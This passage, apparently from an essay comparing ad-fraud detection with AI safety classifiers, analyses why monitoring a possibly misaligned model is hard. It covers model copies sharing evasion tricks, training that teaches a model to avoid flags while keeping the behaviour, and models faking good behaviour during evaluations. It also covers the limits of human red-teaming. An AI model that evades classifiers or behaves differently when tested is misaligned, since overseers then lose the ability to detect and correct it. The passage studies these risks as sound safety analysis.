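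The model of gains and costs is also harder to apply. The company may not know the AI model's goal, so it can't estimate the gain from evasion or set a penalty that would deter it. Banning accounts doesn't help, because the same AI model continues to serve everyone else. The nearest equivalent is retraining or withdrawing the AI model, which costs the company far more than closing an account.

The formula for repeated attempts may fail badly too, because copies of a model share the same weights and probably many of the same tricks. Ten thousand independent attempts, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of evading the classifier, would produce one success on average. But if ten thousand copies all use the same trick, the classifier may catch nearly all of them or almost none. Training could also provide feedback, because if the company penalises a model whenever the classifier flags it, the model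 may learn to avoid the flag without giving up the behaviour.

Unlike an advertiser dealing with a farm, the company can run the model thousands of times, examine its activations and change its training. But tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes this, and would fail if a model faked good behaviour during an evaluation. The closest parallel in advertising is the bimage operators' practice of showing inspectors a harmless page, but we can't infer from it how likely a model is to do something similar.

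Human testers can provide some reassurance. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* argues that if people who try hard to cause a failure can't do it, the failure won't happen by chance. This is a good argument about accidents, as long as the testers are thorough. It is much weaker if the model is better than the testers at finding gaps in the classifier.
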